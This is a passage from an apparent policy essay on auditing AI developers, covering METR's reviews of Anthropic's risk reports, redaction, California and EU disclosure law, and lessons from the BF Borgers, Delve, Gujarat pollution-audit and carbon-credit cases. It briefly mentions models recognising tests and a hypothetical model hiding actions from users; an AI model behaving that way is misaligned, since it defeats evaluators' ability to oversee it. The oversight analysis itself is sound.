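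Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was much longer, and its section on misalignment makes eight main claims and gives the argument for each. Its list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR reviewed two sections of the report under different terms.

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they describe their October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but changed no conclusions. Their account of these changes is good evidence about the published review, but readers would not learn of a review that Anthropic had vetoed entirely.

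Anthropic announced a closer arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the material might help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give a METR team "employee-like access" and let the team publish its conclusions.

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, which comes to about 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. A NeurIPS panel would spend 40 to 60 hours on a paper. The staff held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

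METR published the results on 5 November in two documents. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's August claims, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's own estimate of the speed-up. Four days later, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, under another set of terms.

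| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October review of the misalignment section | The internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| November review of the automated research section | A private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
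| November assessment of acceleration | The same high-access arrangement | The same |
| November summary for Mythos 5.2 | Customer-style access to the model and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit METR's draft, with METR approving the final text |

The November access was unusually deep. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which included training measurements, the computing power used for different kinds of training, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. This access has some features of AAL-2, but it still required trust. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR could question the people who had produced the scores, but it did not reproduce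 them itself.

### The public wording and the private estimate

Anthropic acknowledged in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors as work not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

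The public sentence is as consistent with a speed-up of 1.2 as with one of 1.97. A reader who assumed 1.2 would think Anthropic had plenty of time before it reached the threshold of two, but at 1.97 a small error in the estimate could mean it was already over. The sentence did match Anthropic's best guess, and Anthropic believed the estimate was probably too high, if anything. The company also gave METR the private figures that made the criticism possible. But the public version left out the uncertainty. Anthropic could have published "probably just under two, but possibly more" without disclosing any training method.

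METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. The public learned this about twelve weeks after the risk report came out.

METR's estimate for October was higher than Anthropic's public wording in August, but the two don't measure quite the same thing. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate includes speed-up from all causes, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. If the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 0.8 of that rise, AI alone would have brought it to 1.8. Anyone comparing the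 estimate with a limit of two needs to know whether the limit applies to the total speed-up or to AI's share.

Anthropic then changed its position on the threshold. In a financial filing on 10 November, quoted by Zinner, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Still, a customer who read only the system card would have missed the statement in the filing, which was the more important of the two.

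### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers speed up. Mowshowitz notes that the withheld material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further.

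Anthropic's reason for the redactions is stronger than ordinary trade secrecy. If the danger is that AI research goes too fast, publishing ways to speed it up would add to that danger. But the redactions also protect the company's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't separate the two motives. Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, gave both reasons and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

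The redactions matter because the remaining evidence is ambiguous. METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Bot Mutiny reports that including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate had hardly changed apart from one jump, and that the internal models rule this out. An outsider with access only to released models could therefore reach the wrong conclusion even with a correct analysis.

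METR had some protection that the hiring-software auditors described earlier did not obviously have. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers at least know where the gaps are, and that METR considers its case stronger than the public version suggests. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

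METR could not overrule a redaction, but under the NeurIPS proposal a panel could decide that material was safe to publish and move the claim into the public tier. Giving an outside body that power would be a large step, and companies might respond by sharing less. A milder version would let the outsider publish its opinion on whether each redaction was necessary, without revealing the redacted material. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress demand the full report.

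Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that better access is enough. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't yet make standardised claims about the loss of human control that anyone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. Financial auditors can work in private partly because outsiders broadly know what they are checking and how. When the methods are still in dispute, confidential review hides the arguments that other researchers would need to improve them. This is a good reason to publish the reasoning and measurement methods even when the numbers have to stay secret.

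### Legal duties in California and the EU

Anthropic chose to give METR access. Anthropic says it also signed an accord with the White House in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Laws in California and the European Union place some limits on what a company can do if it doesn't choose to give outsiders access.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety documents, which they may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This makes it harder to invent a justification later. But the retention requirement covers only what developers cut from the documents, so it doesn't require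 them to keep transcripts that never appeared there.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the biggest companies. Developer B might avoid a penalty because its sentence is about a model hiding its actions from users, while the law defines catastrophic risk by harm such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law also exempts statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. B's employees may well have acted in good faith, so the dispute would be over whether it was reasonable to write "the conditions we assessed" when the assessment consisted of an afternoon of reading.

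The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must give the AI Office their full safety report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They must also publish a summary if the public needs the information to assess or reduce those risks, but they can remove sensitive material from it. They must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

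Article 55 of the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, as Vishwarupe and colleagues note. If Developer B's model fell into that category, reading some files for an afternoon would not meet the requirement, however carefully B worded the result.

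## False and empty reports in financial and security auditing

Companies sometimes pay accountants to do little more than Developer B's employees did, reading some files and asking a few questions. Accountants have rules that set the wording for reporting each kind of engagement, and someone who did a smaller job isn't allowed to use the wording of a larger one.

### What accountants may write after each kind of work

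The audit of a company's annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence. The auditors work out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, test the company's safeguards against error, and check a sample of entries against outside evidence. They might ask the bank to confirm a balance, or count the stock in the warehouse. They can then give a positive opinion.

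A review gives limited assurance. The accountants mostly question managers and look for figures that don't fit together, such as sales that rose while deliveries fell. They usually don't write to the bank or visit the warehouse, so they may state only that they came across nothing to suggest a serious error. Auditors of American listed companies audit the annual accounts and review the quarterly ones.

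In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant settle on a list of specific checks. The accountant carries them out and reports the result of each, without giving an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

| Engagement | Typical wording for accounts | Similar wording for a developer's test results |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the accounts present fairly, in all material respects, the company's financial position." | "In our opinion, the reported rate of hidden actions is accurate in all material respects." |
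| Limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the accounts are materially misstated." | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the reported rate is materially wrong." |
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We compared 40 invoices with the ledger and found two differences." | "We rescored 29 of the 200 runs and found one difference." |

Developer B wrote that it "found no evidence" of hidden actions, which is close to the wording for limited assurance. An accountant who uses that wording must name the standard they followed, which requires them to question managers and analyse the figures first. B named no standard, so readers could not assume it had done any minimum amount of work. The third kind of wording would have suited B better: "We read the training records, the safety policy and some results for an earlier model, and found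 no mention of hidden actions."

A client who commissions agreed-upon procedures can leave out the check most likely to find a problem. Accountants traditionally restricted these reports to the parties who had agreed to the checks and could judge whether they were enough. AI developers publish system cards for everyone, including people who would not know that an important check was missing.

Readers also have to notice the wording. "The accounts are fair" and "we saw nothing to suggest that the accounts are unfair" both sound like a pass, and an investor in a hurry could mistake a review for an audit. But the same few sentences appear in every company's accounts, so investors can learn what they mean. Each AI developer words its restrictions differently, so a customer who has learned to read one system card may still misread the next. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels could give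 AI auditors a shared scale, but no professional rule requires auditors to use it.

### BF Borgers and the copied audit files

American auditors of listed companies must follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In each audit report, they state that they complied. BF Borgers, a firm owned by the accountant Benjamin Borgers, made this statement in audit reports included in more than 500 company filings. On 3 May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced charges that the statement was false (SEC, 2024).

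According to the SEC, BF Borgers staff followed Borgers's instructions to take workpapers (the files that document an audit) from earlier engagements for the same clients, change the dates, and pass them off as records of the current year's work. The files regularly described planning meetings, at which auditors are supposed to discuss the client's business and risks, that never took place. They also showed that Borgers and a second, quality-control reviewer had approved the work, when neither had. An audit firm may not issue a report without that second review.

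The firm had 369 clients whose filings between January 2021 and June 2023 relied on its audits and reviews. The SEC found that more than 1,500 of these filings, or at least 75%, included work that fell short of the PCAOB's standards. That count is much higher than the 500 filings with a false statement in the audit report because it covers quarterly reviews as well as audits.

BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, a total of less than $9,400 per affected filing. Both also accepted a permanent ban on practising as accountants before the SEC. The ban was probably the heavier penalty for the firm, which depended on listed companies for its income. Both settled without admitting or denying the SEC's formal findings, which were never tested at trial.

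The PCAOB's standards made this case much easier to bring than a case against Developer B would be. BF Borgers had stated that it followed those standards, which required planning, supervision and a second review. Investigators showed that the statement was false by establishing that these steps had not happened. Developer B named no rules that an investigator could show it had broken.

The copied files also show why an inspector should not look at one file alone. A workpaper from last year with this year's date on it can be complete and consistent, because most of it records real work or was at least good enough to pass before. The copying shows up only when someone compares the two years. A developer could do the same with transcripts from an earlier model by changing the version name and the dates. Publishing a digest of each file would not expose this, since changing a single date produces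 a new digest. A checker would have to compare the text of the transcripts with those for the earlier model. Two models will sometimes give the same short answer, but hundreds of identical long answers would show that the transcripts were copied.

### The allegations against Delve

SOC 2 is a type of security report designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An independent accounting firm examines how a company protects its data and gives an opinion. In a Type II report, the firm also tests whether the protections worked over a period of months. Many large businesses ask for a SOC 2 report before they buy software. The company being examined describes its own systems, but the accounting firm must design the tests and write the conclusions.

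Delve sells software and support that help companies get through this process. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In late December 2025, an unknown sender emailed hundreds of its customers and said that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their confidential reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. A group of customers then pooled what they knew and anonymously published an article, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), in March. It alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms merely signed them.

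DeepDelver also alleges that Delve's platform supplied evidence for customers to submit, including minutes of board meetings that had never happened, three invented security incidents and a list of ten default risks, and that customers only had to click to accept it. It writes that Delve marked training, background checks and laptop security as complete for employees who had done none of these.

#### What the leaked reports show

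Press accounts of the case, such as Chio (2026), *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, usually report the allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. The figure of 493 is a count of files that share one sentence. The leak contained 575 files, of which 81 were forms for a different security standard, ISO 27001. DeepDelver searched the other 494 for stock sentences and found one, about software that scans devices, in 493 of them. An ungrammatical sentence about "an organization-wide Information Security Policies" appeared in 492. The group also compared some pairs of reports more fully.

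Those sentences also come from the description of the company's systems, which the company is supposed to write. Companies often start that part from a template. A shared template suggests the descriptions were careless, and perhaps untrue, but it does not show that the auditor skipped the tests.

The auditor's own part of the reports is more damaging. The leak included 259 Type II reports, and DeepDelver found the same tests and conclusions in all of them. Every report stated that four protections could not be tested because the relevant event had not occurred. One was the deletion of departing customers' data, which could not be tested because, according to the reports, no customer had left. All 259 also stated that there had been no security incident and no significant change of staff or responsibilities, and the sentence about security incidents was missing the same word each time ("because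 there no security incidents reported"). For cybersecurity insurance, every report gave a conclusion about cyber incidents rather than about whether the company was insured.

If 259 separate companies each had a 98% chance of keeping all their customers for three months, the chance that all of them did so would be 0.98²⁵⁹, or about 0.5%. Few young software companies keep customers that reliably, and the reports would need two more coincidences, on incidents and staff, to be true. Some of the leaked files were system tests with nonsense company names such as "sdf", so the number of real companies may be a little lower, but this barely changes the result.

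These conclusions resemble Developer B's sentence more closely than anything in the BF Borgers case does. "We could not test this, because the event did not occur" is a restricted claim that admits a gap and gives the reason. A reader would normally take it as a sign that an auditor had looked for departed customers and found none. If DeepDelver is right, the admission was part of the template. A customer with only one report could not have known this, because the sentence is reasonable for a single company.

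Other details suggest that the conclusions were written first. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had added a description of its business, a network diagram or a signature. One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number under the opinion. The spreadsheet contained error messages like those a faulty script produces.

The group has an obvious grievance, since its members paid Delve and say they lost business as a result. But it published the leaked files, so others can repeat its searches. The files cannot show what the audit firms did outside them, so in principle a firm could have examined each client's evidence properly and then reported the result in standard words. That would explain a sentence like "no exceptions noted", but it is a much weaker explanation for 259 statements that no customer had left.

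#### Delve's denial

Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, answered the December email within days. He told customers that the email's claims were false and that "there is no impact to the validity of your audit report". He wrote that human error had made a document with links to draft reports public, and that nobody had broken into the company's systems. Delve also published an account of its process, saying that no two audit reports were the same. After the article came out in March, Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

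Delve had also told one customer that the drafts were only a starting point. DeepDelver tested this by comparing a client's draft with the final report and found that the only difference was the audit firm's digital signature. The group says the same was true for the other clients in the spreadsheet.

By April the company had changed its tone and said it would remove substandard audit firms from its network and offer customers free repeat audits and security tests, according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Kaushik conceded that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. This amounts to admitting that some of the audits were poor, but not that Delve wrote their conclusions. The Tech reported that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, dropped the company.

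#### What others have established since

In May 2026, Chio stressed that Delve denied the allegations and that they remained unproven. He runs a company that sells checks on suppliers, so he benefits if buyers lose faith in SOC 2. No court ruling or regulatory sanction against Delve appears to have followed. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists Delve among the defendants in a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Delve had earlier certified another defendant, Berrie AI. The claims against Delve in that suit are only accusations until a judge or jury decides them.

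The accounting profession has responded without mentioning Delve. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) explains that accounting firms in its peer review programme must have another firm examine their work every three years. In May 2026 the AICPA alerted these reviewers to firms that rely too heavily on outside SOC 2 platforms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports the AICPA's position that engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, designed without regard to the client's own risks, do not meet professional standards. Using a standard template would therefore be a poor defence for an auditor who produced such reports, though this does not establish that anyone did so for Delve's customers.

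The alert also tells reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If something looks wrong, such as an implausibly fast audit, they may need to compare several files, often about five, from different partners in the firm, both with one another and with the previous year's. Reviewers can detect copying only if at least two of the files come from the template. Five random files from a large firm would include at least two such files 81% of the time if half of the firm's engagements used the template, but only 26% of the time if a fifth did, so a firm that uses the template for a minority of its clients could well pass.

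A regulator could apply the same method to AI auditors by collecting twenty evaluation reports from one auditor and checking whether they all gave the same reason for leaving a claim ED-undetermined. A single developer's customers could not make this comparison because they would see only that developer's report.

#### How buyers used the reports

DeepDelver's account of trying to sell software with a Delve report gives some idea of how customers treat such documents. Many large customers recorded that the report existed but never opened it, so its limits made no difference to them. Others wanted proof and asked for the results of the penetration test (an attempt by hired experts to break in) or the latest risk assessment. The seller had paid for a penetration test but received only an automated scan. It could not answer most of the questions honestly and lost several deals.

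This is one company's recollection, so we can't tell from it how common each kind of buyer is. But the buyers who found the problem did so by asking for the work behind the report, which took no special access or expertise. A hospital buying an AI model could likewise ask for ten transcripts from the test that the system card describes, and Developer B would have none to send.

Chio points out that a SOC 2 Type II report does not guarantee security, because it covers particular protections over a particular period. One leaked report shows how easily this scope can be overstated. The client had written its own detailed description and stated that the examination covered security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to DeepDelver, the auditor's section contained tests for security only. A reader could have found the discrepancy by comparing the two sections.

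### Files that an outsider can follow

The PCAOB's rule on audit documentation is meant to make the work behind a report visible. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement must be able to tell from the file what the firm did, when, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also identify who did the work and who reviewed it. If the file has no record of a test, the firm cannot make up for that just by telling an inspector that the test happened. Firms must keep the file for seven years. After the deadline for completing it, they may add documents if they record the date, who added them and why, but they may not remove any.

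The ban on removal matters because an auditor under investigation would otherwise be tempted to remove damaging records from the file. Under the same ban, an AI developer could not delete test runs it disliked. If it later decided that a scoring rule had been wrong, a reader of the file would see both the old scores and the new ones.

The rule can't ensure that documents are true, since BF Borgers's files contained the right documents and they were false. But under the rule, an auditor who has done nothing has to forge a file instead of simply having none, and an investigator can ask the supposed participants about each forged meeting.

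AI developers that sign the EU's code of practice or fall under California's SB 53 must keep some records. No comparable rule specifies what outside evaluators of frontier models must keep in their own files, so a second evaluator trying to retrace their work would depend on whatever they chose to save.

### Inspections and their latest results

Audit documentation is of little use unless someone checks it. The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have 100 or more listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. The law requires it to publish a report on each inspection. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the report. A finding there means that the firm signed its opinion without gathering enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been right.

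Such findings have been common. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that inspectors found problems in 39% of the audits they examined in 2024, down from nearly half the year before. At eight mid-sized firms, the figure was about half. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors faulted 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they selected in 2025. These auditors are professionals who have detailed standards and know their work may be inspected. It would be surprising if AI auditors, who have neither detailed standards nor inspectors, were doing better.

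The four largest firms, the Big Four, have improved a great deal on paper. Their combined rate of Part I.A findings in PCAOB inspections was 26% in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the 2025 rates as 5% for Deloitte and for Ernst & Young, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. PwC's figure represents six of 64 audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

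The firms may have become better at auditing. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), a statement from the audit industry's own body, presents the falling rates as evidence of meaningful progress but cautions that inspection findings are not a full assessment of a firm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on a Columbia Law School site, questions the results. The earlier trend would have brought the combined rate to between 14% and 17%. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a single year, and the post estimates the odds of this happening by chance at about one in 6,000.

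That calculation rules out luck, but the improvement could still come from better audits, gentler inspections or an easier selection of audits to inspect. The post suggests that inspections became gentler. Since President Trump returned to office, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget and staff. Audit firms can ask the board to change a draft inspection report, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version. Last year's four reports all had the same date, but this year's are dated from 21 May to 22 July, possibly because some firms contested their findings. The PCAOB also published a staff study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement, but published none for this one.

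The author admits that this case piles "one speculation on top of another", which is unavoidable because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret. Companies that employ the Big Four can find out more, since their audit committees are free to ask the auditor what changed between the draft and the final report. For everyone else, the 8% figure is a safety claim whose evidence is confidential, much like Anthropic's redacted estimates of its own research speed.

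No regulator regularly reopens AI auditors' files and publishes how often their audits fell short. New York came closest when the State Comptroller's staff reread the city's published hiring audits, but this was a single check of one department's work. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, but nobody has the job of inspecting METR. If governments do create an inspector for AI audits, the PCAOB's recent results suggest that it should publish from the start how it chose which audits to inspect and how many draft findings it dropped after the auditor objected.

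### Penalties for the auditor

The PCAOB and the SEC can fine auditors and stop them from working for listed companies, but these penalties often come late. BF Borgers's faulty work went into filings from January 2021, and the ban came in May 2024. By then investors had relied on some of those accounts for more than three years, so the fine serves mainly to deter other auditors.

In AI, the Californian and European fines apply to developers, and neither law gives regulators a simple way to bar a bad auditor. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 are a partial exception because many hold an accreditation they can lose, but their certificates do not cover how a model behaves. An evaluator who copied last year's transcripts into this year's report would have no licence to lose, though they could lose clients, and a client or prosecutor might bring a fraud case.

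## What environmental auditing shows about payment and measurement

An honest AI evaluator can lose clients if a developer dislikes its findings and hires someone more lenient next time. Fines and bans punish bad audits afterwards but don't remove this pressure. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator tried to remove it by no longer letting factories choose or pay their auditors.

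### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and reports to the state's pollution board. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audits were unreliable, even though an auditor caught filing false reports could lose their certification and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

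Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but collecting and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. An auditor who did all the work would have lost money, so some auditors were presumably writing down readings they had never taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution board, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

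| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks by independent engineers | None that auditors knew of | A random 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how well readings matched the rechecks |
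| How much more often auditors than rechecks put a reading within the legal limit | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked some plants still under the old rules, without telling the auditors. The results for airborne dust were especially bad. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. Engineers who measured the same chimneys found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that band.

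Accurate readings can bunch just below a limit, because a plant may clean up only as much as the law requires. The rechecks in Gujarat ruled out this explanation there. An AI regulator that collected many developers' results could look for similar bunching below danger thresholds, but it would have to rerun some of the tests to find out what caused it.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some remained. Auditors still placed 39% of dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

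Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' own research network, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. In the paper, nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

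The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Honest audits changed what factories did where the regulator was likely to act on the results. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in the first year, a problem that choosing auditors at random does not solve.

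### Which parts of the reform can be separated

Random assignment, central payment at a fixed rate and the rechecks all began at the same time at the same plants. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed. A government that adopted only random assignment could not cite the Gujarat results as evidence that random assignment would work alone.

The accuracy bonus started a year later than the other changes, so there is some separate evidence about its effect. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules, which had been falling, jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. But every plant under the new rules got the bonus at the same time, so this comparison was not randomised. The researchers had also just shown auditors how accurate their first-year readings were, and that feedback might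 have improved reporting without any bonus.

The evidence on rechecks is weaker still. When the researchers began secretly rechecking plants still under the old rules, audit firms whose work had recently been rechecked reported more accurately at those plants. They may have realised that their reports there could now be checked too.

Higher pay alone probably explains little of the auditors' greater honesty. Measuring properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average payment rose by 21,000, so the average auditor earned no extra profit by becoming honest. Without rechecks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings. Without random assignment, factories could still have hired the most lenient firm, and at the old price, randomly assigned auditors could not have afforded to do the work. This reasoning by Duflo and colleagues is persuasive,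 but the experiment did not test it.

Gujarat kept much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of research on development programmes, the board in 2012 approved random assignment of auditors, a set fee paid by plants, and rechecks by academics, and introduced them in January 2015. 3ie does not list the accuracy bonus. Software now assigns the auditors so that officials can't do favours. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might fade if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors, which a two-year study could not rule out.

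India issued national rules for environmental audits in August 2025. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* explains that the rules also require auditors to be assigned at random, but don't require audit reports to be published, and let a government official's report override the auditor's. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the scheme still needs pooled fees, because auditors become lenient when their income depends on satisfying clients.

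### Applying this to AI auditors

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, complained that proposals for AI audits focused on those that companies commission, pay for and control. They wanted AI policy to borrow from other fields, where the rules for choosing and paying auditors vary widely. Brundage and colleagues would require AI auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

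Under a scheme like Gujarat's, each frontier developer would pay a fee into a common fund, and a public body would choose its evaluator at random. A second evaluator would rerun some of the tests. With these rules, Developer B could not have used two of its own employees as evaluators, and an evaluator who spent only an afternoon reading would risk being caught.

Random assignment would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were available for 473 plants, and any certified firm could sample waste water. Few organisations can test a frontier model for help with biological weapons, and a random draw might pick one that specialises in hacking. The public body could limit the draw to evaluators qualified for each test, but sometimes only one would qualify. An evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest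 that assignments should last longer than a year where learning about a client is costly, as in financial auditing.

Removing payment would not be enough. METR worked unpaid at Anthropic, but the company still controlled what METR could see and publish. Assigned evaluators would need a right of access that a developer could not withdraw if it disliked their findings.

### How a carbon credit comes to be verified

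A carbon credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, kept out of the atmosphere. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. To earn credits, a project developer, such as a firm that protects a forest, chooses a calculation method approved by a registry. The largest voluntary registry is Verra. The developer hires an auditor to check the project's plan, runs the project, and hires an auditor again to check the results. Verra's staff review the audit before Verra issues the credits.

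The number of credits depends on a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the project. Suppose a developer predicts that loggers would clear 1,000 hectares of a forest, and they clear only 400, so the developer gets credit for saving 600. If loggers would have cleared only 460 hectares without the project, judging by similar unprotected forest, the project saved 60 hectares and the developer received ten times as many credits as it should have. An auditor could confirm the 400 hectares from satellite images, and confirm that the developer calculated the 1,000 by an approved method, without noticing that the baseline was too high.

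Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities* quotes the forest researcher Thales West's point that developers gain from gloomy baselines, because the more catastrophic the predicted deforestation, the more credits a project can claim. (REDD+ is a United Nations framework for paying to protect forests.)

### Credited and actual reductions

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies covering 2,346 projects and almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. It estimated that less than 16% of the credits it covered represented real emission reductions.

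| Type of project | Estimated share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No statistically significant reduction |
| Changing how American forests are managed | No statistically significant reduction |

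Probst and colleagues counted the last two rows as zero when calculating the overall figure, which is harsh because failing to find a clear effect does not prove there was none. The estimates for deforestation also depend heavily on which unprotected forest a researcher chooses for comparison. Two research teams studied the same 26 projects and estimated the real share at 10.5% and 18.5%. These estimates differ by 8 percentage points, but both are more than 80 points below the 100% that buyers paid for.

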